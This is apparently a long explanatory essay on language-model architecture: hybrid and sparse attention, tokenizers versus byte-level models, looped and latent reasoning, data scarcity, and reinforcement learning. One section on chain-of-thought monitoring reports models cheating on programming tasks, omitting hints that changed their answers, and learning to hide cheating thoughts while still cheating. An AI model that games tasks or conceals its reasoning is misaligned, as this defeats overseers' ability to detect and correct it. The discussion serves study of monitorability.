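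DeepSeek built this model from an existing one with full attention. It first trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the existing model's attention weights, then trained the whole network on another 944 billion tokens with the selection switched on. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality on short or long texts, and on one independent long-context test the sparse version scored four points higher in reasoning mode.

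The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, which limits the saving. On a million tokens, the main attention computation falls from 500 billion pairs to about 2 billion, but the indexer scores all 500 billion. *IndexCache* (2026) describes the indexer as needing roughly a tenth of the computation of the attention it replaces, so the total saving is closer to tenfold than to 250-fold. To reduce the indexer's work, *IndexCache* reuses one layer's selection in other layers, as does *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

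Selection alone also leaves the cache as large as before, so *DeepSeek-V4* first merges neighbouring tokens into shared entries. Each merged entry serves as both key and value. According to figures in *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026), the cache for 32 texts, each about 65,000 tokens long, takes up a total of 14.6 gigabytes in a 43-layer DeepSeek-V4 model. That is about 7 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 in the Llama model.

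Merging complicates speculative decoding. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains that a merged entry is valid only for the exact text it came from. A system that compares several possible continuations therefore has to keep their compressed histories consistent.

### What developers shipped

Many open models from 2025 and 2026 are hybrids, which use full attention in some layers and a method that needs less compute in the rest.

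| Model | Layers with full attention | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba (2024) | 1 in 8 | Mamba |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | 1 in 8 | Linear attention |
| MiniMax-M2 (2025) | All | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | None | Sparse attention |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | 7 of 27 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 1 in 4 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 24 of 93 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| AliceAI-Foundation (2026) | 1 in 4 | Kimi Delta Attention |

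Kimi K3 is the most important entry because of its size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. The paper takes the model's layer counts from its published configuration. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish comparable details.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, by contrast returned to full attention in every layer for M2 in October 2025, after building two large models with linear attention in seven of every eight layers. The company explained that its hybrids had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks in small experiments, but at larger scale they were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. It also found the software for linear attention less mature. Training used the chips inefficiently,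 and features that users rely on, such as reusing the cache when many requests start with the same text, needed more work.

Moonshot published its results for Kimi Linear, a hybrid model, the same week and reached the opposite conclusion. It trained the hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens and reported that the hybrid did better. The hybrid also needed up to 75% less cache and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

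The two results conflict less than they seem to, because MiniMax used an older form of linear attention, without the delta rule, and half as large a share of full-attention layers. Still, small tests can mislead. MiniMax's hybrids looked better at small scale than they turned out to be, and Gundlach and colleagues found that small experiments understate the transformer's advantage over older recurrent networks.

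### The argument over a successor

Some of those most closely associated with the transformer expect or want something better. Dubach quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling students he would bet on a new architecture bringing a gain "as big" as the transformer's over the LSTM. Llion Jones, one of the eight authors of the 2017 transformer paper, said in October 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers and complained that the field's focus on them discouraged exploration.

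Dubach goes further and says the architecture's limits have been proved. Part of his evidence is a theorem that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes make up facts. That is a poor argument for a new architecture, because the theorem applies whatever network computes the probabilities. His stronger evidence is a result by Alman and Yu that some tasks are beyond every method that uses less compute than quadratic attention. He takes this as a reason to expect hybrids rather than a complete replacement. Both the result and the locker example favour keeping some attention.

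The transformer's record against rivals is also good. In a bibliography of efficient alternatives, Gwern Branwen concluded in mid-2023 that none had replaced the standard design outside a few niches. He also noted that gains from modified transformers often turn out smaller than reported, and that programmers can tune the plain version very closely to the hardware. Dubach cites a later survey that found only transformers among the top ten models on every major benchmark. The hybrids have since done better, but purely recurrent models have not. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 102 models as of September 2026, including xLSTM, a recurrent network. It has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3.

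Fujitsu has made some of the largest claims for a transformer replacement. Its PHOTON architecture groups tokens into blocks and does most of its computation on the blocks, so it has far fewer positions to store and compare. Fujitsu's *A Hierarchical Architecture Achieves Up to 475× Higher Output Tokens per GPU* (2026) describes a 1.2-billion-parameter model that produced up to 475 times as much text per chip as a transformer, with a modest loss of quality that combining nine of its answers made up.

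The factor of 475 applies to many answers written in parallel, not to how soon a single answer appears. News On Japan's *Fujitsu’s PHOTON Takes Aim at the Giants of Generative AI* gives a roughly eightfold advantage for a demonstration that split one question into 66 parallel queries.

Mynavi News reports that Fujitsu announced results for much larger models in December 2026. The company converted two existing transformers to the PHOTON design, one with 118 billion parameters and one with 594 billion. On texts of about a million tokens, the converted models produced 11.4 and 9.3 times as much output as the originals, with about the same accuracy. Fujitsu also trained a 35-billion-parameter PHOTON model from scratch. It averaged 56.5% on 26 benchmarks, compared with 37.6% for Google's Gemma 4 26B, and scored higher than Gemma on 21 of them.

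The conversions are better evidence than the comparison with Gemma, since they compare each model with its own earlier version. The Gemma comparison mixes the effect of the architecture with differences in training. The average is a geometric mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. A model that scores 60% on 25 tests and 1% on a 26th averages 51%. Fujitsu did not disclose the individual scores, according to Head Topics' *富士通、国産LLM「Kozuchi PHOTON 35B A3B」を開発し性能向上を公表*. All of these figures come from the company, and outside tests of the converted models would be far more informative.

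### Is a hybrid still a transformer?

Kimi K3 and all recent DeepSeek models are transformers in the broad sense of a stack of layers in which one part moves information between positions and another transforms each position separately. None of them meets the narrower definition, which requires full attention in every layer. DeepSeek still calls V4.1-Flash a transformer, although its 40 layers are arranged in an unusual new way, as a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. Most prompt tokens skip the full decoder computation. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating output.

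Attention now occupies only a quarter of the layers in Moonshot's and Qwen's models. Nvidia's experiment showed that models without any attention are worse at exact recall, so those few layers do something the others can't. Attention is therefore better described as changed than as demoted or dropped. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* predicts that the largest models will keep a minority of layers with access to the whole context. It says a leading model with only fixed-size states would prove it wrong.

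The conversions also affect premise 3 of the argument for persistence, that a rival must beat a large installed base. DeepSeek's sparse attention and Fujitsu's large PHOTON models both started from trained transformers, as DiffusionGemma did. A new design that can inherit existing weights doesn't have to be pretrained from scratch, so the installed base protects the transformer less than it first seems to. It may protect language modelling more, because the inherited weights were trained to predict text.

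### How a tokenizer splits a word

Suppose byte pair encoding starts from a tiny training text that contains "her" five times, "here" three times and "berry" twice. The pair "e" and "r" occurs ten times, more than any other, so the first merge creates the token "er". The next merges create "her" and then "here". If the vocabulary stops growing there, "here" is a single token, while "berry" is split into the four tokens "b", "er", "r" and "y". The algorithm chooses these splits by how often letters appeared together, without using the words' meanings.

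Real tokenizers make thousands of such merges. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" at the start of a text, but treats it as one token after a space. Either way, the network receives index numbers instead of letters. To count the letter "r", it must have learned from other text that the token "berry" contains two. This is why strong language models could write an essay about strawberries and still miscount the letters in the word. Branwen blames the same encoding for GPT-3's poor rhymes.

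Other failures are more serious. A typing error can replace one familiar token with several rare ones. Text in languages that were scarce in the tokenizer's training data splits into many more tokens, so speakers of those languages pay more and fit less into the context. A 2023 study found that the same content can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The tokenizer may also contain tokens that almost never appeared in the network's training data. Users discovered in 2023 that some of these, including a Reddit username, made GPT-3 behave erratically.

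Developers accept these faults because tokens make texts shorter. An English token covers about four bytes, so a model that reads raw bytes has about four times as many positions and sixteen times as many attention scores. The tokenizer is partly a way to reduce the computation that attention requires, as Branwen points out. More efficient ways of handling long sequences therefore make the tokenizer easier to remove.

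### Models that read bytes

The Byte Latent Transformer, which Meta introduced in December 2024, reads bytes but does most of its computation on groups of them. A small network predicts each next byte, and a new group begins wherever the prediction is uncertain. After "strawb", for instance, the remaining letters are easy to predict and can share a group. A large transformer processes the groups, and a small decoder turns its output back into bytes. The model therefore uses more computation where the text is hard to predict.

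Meta compared it with a model of the Llama 3 design, using 8 billion parameters and the same training compute for each.

| Test (scores in percent) | Tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven standard benchmarks | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Manipulating letters and words | 27.5 | 54.1 |
| Spelling out a word | 1.1 | 99.9 |

A version of Llama trained on 16 times as much data scored only 20.0 on the letter and word tests, so more data didn't fix the problem. On the standard benchmarks, however, the byte model leads by only about one point.

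H-Net, from 2025, removes the separate small predictor and learns where to place the boundaries during ordinary training. It uses Mamba layers to process the long sequence of bytes efficiently. With equal data and compute, an H-Net with one level of grouping beat a token-based transformer. With two levels, it matched a token-based transformer twice its size. The advantage was larger for Chinese, computer code and DNA, where byte pair encoding finds less useful units. But the models had only about a billion parameters, so the results may not hold at the size of a leading system.

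Existing models can also be converted to read bytes instead of subword tokens. The Allen Institute for AI made Bolmo by converting its Olmo 3 models this way, using less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The converted models beat the originals at understanding characters and came close on most other tasks.

A more radical option is to show the model a picture of the text. PIXEL, a small model from 2022, learned to fill in missing patches in images of English text. It was trained on the same text as BERT and did slightly worse on languages in the Latin alphabet, but much better on scripts that neither model had seen in training. In 2025 DeepSeek used images to compress text. Its DeepSeek-OCR model recovered about 97% of a page when the image used a tenth as many tokens as the text, and about 60% when it used a twentieth. Losing 3% of the words may be fine for old conversation history,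 but not for a contract or a program.

These tests measure how well a model reads, and they don't establish that training on pictures of text is worth its cost. Pictures also address only the input, since the model still needs some unit for writing its answer.

### Why one is easier to drop than the other

A developer could drop the tokenizer without most users noticing. The model would still read and write text, and it would still be trained to predict the next piece of it. Users might see better spelling and fairer prices for some languages. The matched experiments suggest that removing the tokenizer reduces quality little, if at all, at least at the model sizes researchers have tried.

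But developers also have little to gain from replacing the tokenizer. A reasoning model can already write a word out letter by letter or run a short program to count the letters. Groups of bytes of varying length also complicate the software that serves many users at once. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash even has a component built on tokens, called Engram, which has 196 billion parameters and looks up stored vectors for short runs of tokens. The tokenizer may therefore survive for years, then disappear completely once a large byte-level model proves cheaper to run.

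Companies have a stronger incentive to replace attention than the tokenizer, because long documents and long chains of thought make attention one of the largest costs of running a model. Yet the developers of the largest open models have kept some attention, because compressing earlier text into a fixed-size summary loses details that users ask for. Over the next several years, models will probably use attention in fewer layers or apply it to fewer tokens, and are less likely to drop it completely. The clearest sign that the tokenizer is being replaced would be a flagship model from a leading developer that processes raw bytes. For attention, it would be a leading model that has no attention layers but can still find one locker number in a million-token list.

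## Reasoning written out in words

Today's reasoning models do much of their work in text that people can read. Writing this chain of thought takes a lot of computation, so some researchers want models to reason in their internal vectors instead, an approach called latent reasoning or, less formally, "neuralese". This change would be easier to notice than new attention layers, which developers can swap in without changing anything a user sees. A model that reasoned in vectors could still learn from human text and answer in it, so dropping written reasoning would not mean dropping language modelling.

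### What a written step adds

Suppose a teacher buys 3 boxes of 24 pencils, gives away 17 pencils and divides the rest equally among 5 tables. To say at once how many each table gets, the network has to multiply, subtract and divide in one pass through its layers, and each operation has to wait for the one before. A model that writes out its steps can do them in separate passes:

| The model writes | Calculation needed |
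|---|---|
| 72 | 3 × 24 |
| 55 | 72 − 17 |
| 11 | 55 ÷ 5 |

Once "72" is part of the text, every later pass can look it up through attention instead of working it out again. Each pass also starts again from the network's first layer. Researchers call the amount of thinking a model can do in a single step its depth (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). A pass through DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a depth of 61 layers. Each pass can build on the result of the previous one, so the model can apply up to 6,100 layers in sequence when it writes 100 tokens.

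Google researchers showed in 2022 how much writing out reasoning helps. They gave PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, a few example problems in its prompt and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the same weights, PaLM solved 18% of the problems when the examples contained only answers and 57% when they contained worked solutions.

Theorists have found that a transformer's design, not just poor training, limits what it can do in a single pass. For instance, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through a long series of swaps if it must answer immediately, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Writing out enough intermediate steps removes this limit.

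### The bandwidth argument

Before the network can start again from its first layer, it has to reduce its last vector to a single token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the choice carries at most

$$\log_2(100{,}000) \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}.$$

A vector in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 114,688 bits, almost 7,000 times as much as a token. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes translating these vectors into words and back as a long-acknowledged bottleneck.

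The ratio overstates the loss, because the next pass receives the key-value cache as well as the token, and the cache keeps information from every layer at every earlier position. This information can only move upwards, so layer 10 can read what earlier positions worked out below layer 10 but not what they worked out in layer 60. A result from the top of the network can get back to the bottom only as a token. Words therefore mainly limit how many steps the model can take in a row, and vectors would help most when a result from a late layer is hard to put into a few words.

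*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and three other forecasters published in April 2025, brought this argument to a wide audience. In it, a fictional leading company lets its models reason in vectors from March 2027, so people can no longer simply read what the models are thinking. The forecasters guessed that real companies had not yet done this because training with vectors was too inefficient for the gain in performance. They expected better training methods to change that by 2027.

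### Feeding the vector back in

Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta and the University of California San Diego introduced in December 2024, lets a model reason without writing the steps in words. An ordinary model picks a token, looks up its vector and sends that vector into the first layer. Coconut instead sends the vector that comes out of the last layer straight back into the first layer at the next position. In the pencil problem, the model would pass on a vector instead of writing "72". Special markers switch this mode on and off, and the model still gives its final answer in words.

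Nobody has a collection of such vectors for a model to imitate, so the researchers first trained the model on complete written solutions. They then replaced the first step with vectors, then the first two steps, and so on. The loss covered only the remaining text, so the model had to learn vectors that helped it predict that text.

The researchers tested GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards, on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles about made-up categories. In the harder set, the model has to search through many connections to find the few that lead to the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

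| Method | School mathematics | Simple logic | Logic with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Written steps gradually removed | 30.0 | 99.8 | 98.2 |

Written steps were clearly better in mathematics, but Coconut produced only about a third as many tokens and vectors. Coconut led by almost 20 points on the harder puzzles. The researchers suggested that a vector can represent several possible routes at once, while a written step commits the model to one.

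But the last row gives reason to doubt this. That method also removes the written steps gradually, without replacing them, and it did slightly better than Coconut on the same puzzles. So the gain there may come mostly from the gradual training, not the vectors.

The company Pathway has a newer model, BDH-CQ, that also reasons in vectors. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, its developers say it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles, which leading language models already solve almost perfectly, so the claim is more about cost than ability. Grid puzzles also provide little evidence about whether vectors can replace words in programming or law.

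### Running the same layers again

Another way to add computation is to keep the written tokens but process each one for longer. In early 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that does this, using what they call recurrent depth. It has 3.5 billion parameters, and they trained it from scratch on 800 billion tokens.

Two layers first turn the incoming tokens into internal vectors. A core of four layers then runs repeatedly, each time receiving its previous output and those original vectors. Two final layers compute the probabilities for the next token. During training the number of repeats varied randomly around an average of 32, so a user can choose how many to run. With 32 repeats, a token passes through $2 + 4\times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers, although the model stores only eight.

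With a single repeat the model solved no GSM8K problems, and with 32 it solved about 42%. On a set of easy science questions it scored 49% with 4 repeats, 65% with 8, 69% with 16 and 70% with 32, so most of the benefit came early. (It still wrote out its steps on the GSM8K problems, and the repeats made each step more reliable.)

Geiping and colleagues estimated that, at the highest number of repeats, the model used as much computation as one with 50 billion parameters. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) instead says the small model performed as well as a 50-billion-parameter one, which is a much stronger claim. The small model's scores were comparable to those of some older models with 7 billion parameters.

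Looped transformers apply the same idea to a larger group of layers, which they usually run a small, fixed number of times. Google's Universal Transformer did this in 2018. *Tying the Loop* (2026) summarises a 2025 result that a group of $k$ layers run $L$ times nearly matches an ordinary model with $kL$ layers on reasoning tasks. It also mentions a looped model with 770 million parameters that matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion when both were trained on the same data.

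These comparisons hold parameters or data equal, but the looped model can still use more computation. Running 12 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 24 layers once, though it saves the memory needed for the extra weights.

Looping doesn't automatically make the key-value cache smaller either. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes OrbitLM, a looped model with 1.86 billion parameters, in which every layer stores separate keys and values on every pass. The researchers tried keeping only those from the last pass, which the developers of Ouro, another looped model, had found almost harmless. On long chains of thought, OrbitLM's predictions drifted from those it made with the full cache. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, rose from 0.03 to 3.6 over 4,096 tokens. Merging all the passes into a single cache also failed. *Mixture-of-Loops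 Transformer* (2026) cites several other papers on the same memory problem.

Looping a model's layers makes speculative decoding simpler. OrbitLM can draft tokens with one pass through its layers and check them with the full number of passes, so it doesn't need a separate drafting model.

### A looped flagship model

The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, its first flagship model with looped layers, on 23 November 2026. The model has about 750 billion parameters and runs 28 of its layers twice for each token. According to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a Russian news report, Z.ai found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary transformers with equal compute. The company therefore trained the finished GLM-5, an ordinary transformer, further to use the second pass.

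Z.ai first tried this on a model with 30 billion parameters. OhmyNews' *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다*, a partly promotional article, reports that the model's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 19.17% to 30.42% with about 10% more training compute. The exam has only 30 problems, so the model gained three or four. The article also quotes Z.ai's view that memory tasks benefit from more parameters and reasoning tasks from more computation. That would explain why a loop, which adds no parameters, helps most in mathematics and science.

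The looped test model also wrote 10 to 14% fewer tokens on several benchmarks. Inc. Russia attributes this to part of the work moving from the written chain into the loops. The saving is too small to offset the computation added by the second pass, so the benefit of looping has to come from better answers. If answers are 12% shorter, total computation falls only if the loop adds less than about 14% to the work on each token. Running 28 extra layers would add less than that only in a model with more than 200 layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for comparison, has 61.

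To limit memory use, GLM-5.4's two passes share one cache for distant text and keep separate entries only for recent text. The second pass also reuses the first pass's choice of which tokens to attend to. These shortcuts are less drastic than the ones that failed in OrbitLM, but nobody outside Z.ai has shown how well they work on long chains of thought.

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 is as capable as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. At launch, the company did not publish full benchmark tables or the weights, and there were no independent results. Z.ai gave outside programmers access to the model on 2 December, and IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* repeated the claim that day. This access should make independent tests easier, but a good test of the architecture would also need a version of GLM-5 that received the same extra training without the loop.

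Z.ai also admits that GLM-5.4 tends to reason and check its own work for too long, so a second internal pass hasn't made written reasoning unnecessary. The company is now studying loops that run more times on hard problems, and it plans a much larger model with more parameters and greater depth.

### Why words are hard to replace

Training is the biggest obstacle to feeding vectors back in. An ordinary model can train on a whole written solution in a single pass, but Coconut must compute its first vector before its second, so training on a chain of $n$ vectors takes $n+1$ passes in a row. That is manageable for the handful of vectors in the GPT-2 experiment, but it would seriously slow training on a chain of thousands.

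Reinforcement learning is also easier with words. A model tries a problem several times, and its attempts differ because it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. If the model instead feeds a vector straight back into itself, the vector is the same every time, so there are no differing attempts to compare unless somebody adds noise.

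In 2025, researchers at Meta and the University of Amsterdam added noise to blends of token vectors in models with up to 8 billion parameters. These models matched ordinarily trained ones when each had a single attempt, so the obstacle is not absolute. But the best results came from models that trained with the noisy vectors and then reasoned in ordinary words.

Words also stop small errors from building up. If the vector for 72 is slightly off, the model will still write "72" and start the next step from that exact value. With Coconut, the deviation carries into the next step. A calculator, a second model or a later pass can also check a written line such as "3 × 24 = 72", and developers can read the chain to find where a wrong answer came from.

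Looped layers keep most of these advantages. The loops at all positions can run in parallel during training, and the model still produces ordinary tokens that reinforcement learning can use and people can check. This is probably why a flagship model uses loops while Coconut's approach has remained in research.

### How much people can still read

Written reasoning helps safety researchers notice bad behaviour early. When a task needs more steps than a model can do in one pass, the model has to write something down, and a monitor can read it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the actions. If a model reasoned in vectors, monitors could judge only its actions and answers, because researchers can't yet reliably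 translate the vectors into words.

But the written chain is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions along with hints to the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. OpenAI found that punishing a model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to stop writing those thoughts but keep cheating. So models could keep reasoning in words while those words gradually become less informative.

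The question became urgent in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, as saying that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's most advanced models, including Astra, was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

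If Pachocki's figure is right, the amount of reasoning Astra can do in a single pass without writing it out has grown only modestly. Doubling the depth of a 61-layer model adds 61 layers per token, whereas a written chain of 1,000 tokens gives it up to 61,000 layers in a row. A model with dozens of loops could do considerably more reasoning without writing it out.

OpenAI acknowledged that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model, as the Mint opinion column *Caution* points out. It is less clear whether recurrent depth caused this. Raschka (2026) examined the connection in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* and found no evidence for it. He thinks stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. His example is GPT-5.6 Luna, which needed 80% more tokens than its stronger sibling, Sol, to reach similar performance,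 yet no one called Sol harder to understand.

In Z.ai's test two months later, adding a loop shortened the model's output by 10 to 14%, which complicates Raschka's argument. But the looped model was also better at mathematics, so his explanation could account for some or all of the reduction.

*AI 2027* has been partly right so far. It correctly predicted that large developers would become interested in adding hidden computation, and loops arrived before its date of March 2027. But in its scenario, vectors replaced text as the way to carry thoughts from one step to the next. GLM-5.4 still passes its conclusions on as words, and the public descriptions of Astra don't establish that it works differently. The scenario could still come true on time, though the training problems behind the delay are only partly solved. Over the next few years, written reasoning is more likely to stay central but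 get shorter, with more computation for each word.

Developers' intentions will also matter, because they could give up some efficiency to keep reasoning readable. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* reports that Pachocki reaffirmed OpenAI's commitment to readable chains of thought and that the company does not plan a complete move to opaque reasoning. It also says Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar techniques. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. OpenAI did report that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, but it released the model anyway.

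## Learning from experience and video instead of human text

Looped layers change how much computation a model does for each word, but the models that use them still learned first from human writing. Text could lose that role if developers run out of it or find a source from which models learn more. The two leading candidates are video and the results of a model's own actions.

### How much text is left

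Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure excludes text too poor to train on and includes an allowance for the benefit of repeating the rest. They expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

Their 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024 was wrong, partly because models can learn more from carefully filtered web pages than from books and papers, and there are far more of those pages. This is a reason to be cautious about the newer dates too.

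Training sets have grown quickly, though growth has slowed recently. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Meta used about 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 in 2023 and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives a figure of 27 trillion, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives 33 trillion for the Pro version. Training sets therefore grew almost ninefold in one year and then roughly doubled over the next two. If they keep doubling every two years, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2032. The leading closed models may already use more than the models listed here. But training sets also contain repeated and machine-written text, so a set of 33 trillion tokens uses up less than that from the stock of human text.

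Running out of human text would also have a limited effect. With Hoffmann's constants, going from 33 trillion tokens to 300 trillion lowers the loss by only about 0.03 per token. Developers could also keep enlarging their models on a fixed amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could deliver gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the largest models of 2030 to need 1,000 times the compute of those available when it was written. It concludes that synthetic data and other media, such as images and video, can overcome the data problem.

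### Using text again and writing more of it

The simplest way to get more out of a limited supply of text is to train on it several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that repeating text for up to four passes is almost as good as using new text, but that the gains shrink fast after that.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gained more from repeated data by changing how they trained. They used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so discourages memorisation, at 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With 200 million tokens, the combination did as well as their baseline would have done with 5.17 times as much data. They then trained a model an eighth of the size to imitate the group, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

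If that gain held at full scale, it would support a little over two more years of growth in compute at the recent rate of fourfold a year. When developers increase parameters and data equally, the data they need grows with the square root of compute, so five times as much effective data supports about 27 times as much compute. The gain may not hold at that scale, however. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) covers only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on at most 3 billion distinct tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek's training set. It also finds that the best results can require an impractical number of consecutive training steps, which developers can't avoid by buying more chips.

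Developers can also have a model write new training text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tested training on rephrased and expanded versions of real documents. With each method, the best loss that a large group of averaged models could reach fell by at least 0.12. A model trained on the same data also wrote text without a source document, but that text brought no such improvement. Rephrasing probably helps because it starts from real content and presents it in more ways. If the rephrasing model was trained on far more text than the new model, some of the gain also comes from knowledge the rephrasing model adds.

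A known risk of training on machine-written text is that rare words can disappear. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of a text, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 words to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that the word never appears, in which case the successor can't learn it or pass it on. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this kind of decay, which they called model collapse, in a small language model by training each generation on the output of the one before.

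The decay depends heavily on discarding the original data. When Shumailov's team kept 10% of the human text in each round, the damage was minor. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out why for linear regression, a simple statistical method. If each generation's output replaces the old data, the error after $n$ generations is $n$ times the error after one. If the output is added to the old data, the error is at most

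$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2} < 1.65$$

times the error after one generation. Other theoretical work is less reassuring, because it finds that even a small fixed share of unfiltered synthetic data can stop a growing training set from improving the model. Filtering therefore matters as well. It is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the text, and those were the areas where Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data reliable in 2024.

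### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own outputs. In a common version, group relative policy optimization, each round goes as follows.

1. The training program gives the model a problem with a checkable answer.
2. The model writes a group of different attempts.
3. A checker gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
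4. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
5. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, usually with a limit on how far one round can change the model.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

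If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers look for problems that the model solves some of the time.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute used in RL post-training into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the weights. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model produces better attempts but leaves room for fewer attempts or updates.

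DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the best-known demonstration of learning from experience. DeepSeek took a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and applied reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model learned to write longer reasoning and to recheck its steps, but its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the version it offered to users, on some readable worked examples before applying reinforcement learning.

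Absolute Zero, a method that researchers led by Andrew Zhao introduced in May 2025, also removes the human-written problems. One model invents and solves short programming tasks, such as predicting a program's output, finding an input that leads to a given output, or writing a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. The model also earns a reward for inventing tasks it solves only some of the time. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score in mathematics and programming from 40.2 to 50.4.

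The "zero" in both names refers only to the later training. Both base models had already learned from trillions of tokens, most of them written by people.

Newer systems combine several rounds of this training. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or programming, first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then merged the specialists by having one model write answers while the specialists supplied their probabilities for each token. The merged model got feedback on every token, as in pretraining, but on text it had written itself.

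### New abilities or more reliable old ones

In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared models before and after this training using pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew.

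Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 95% of attempts and never solves B.

| Model | Average success with 1 attempt | Average success with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve B.

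The first kind of reply is that pass@$k$ overstates the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts.

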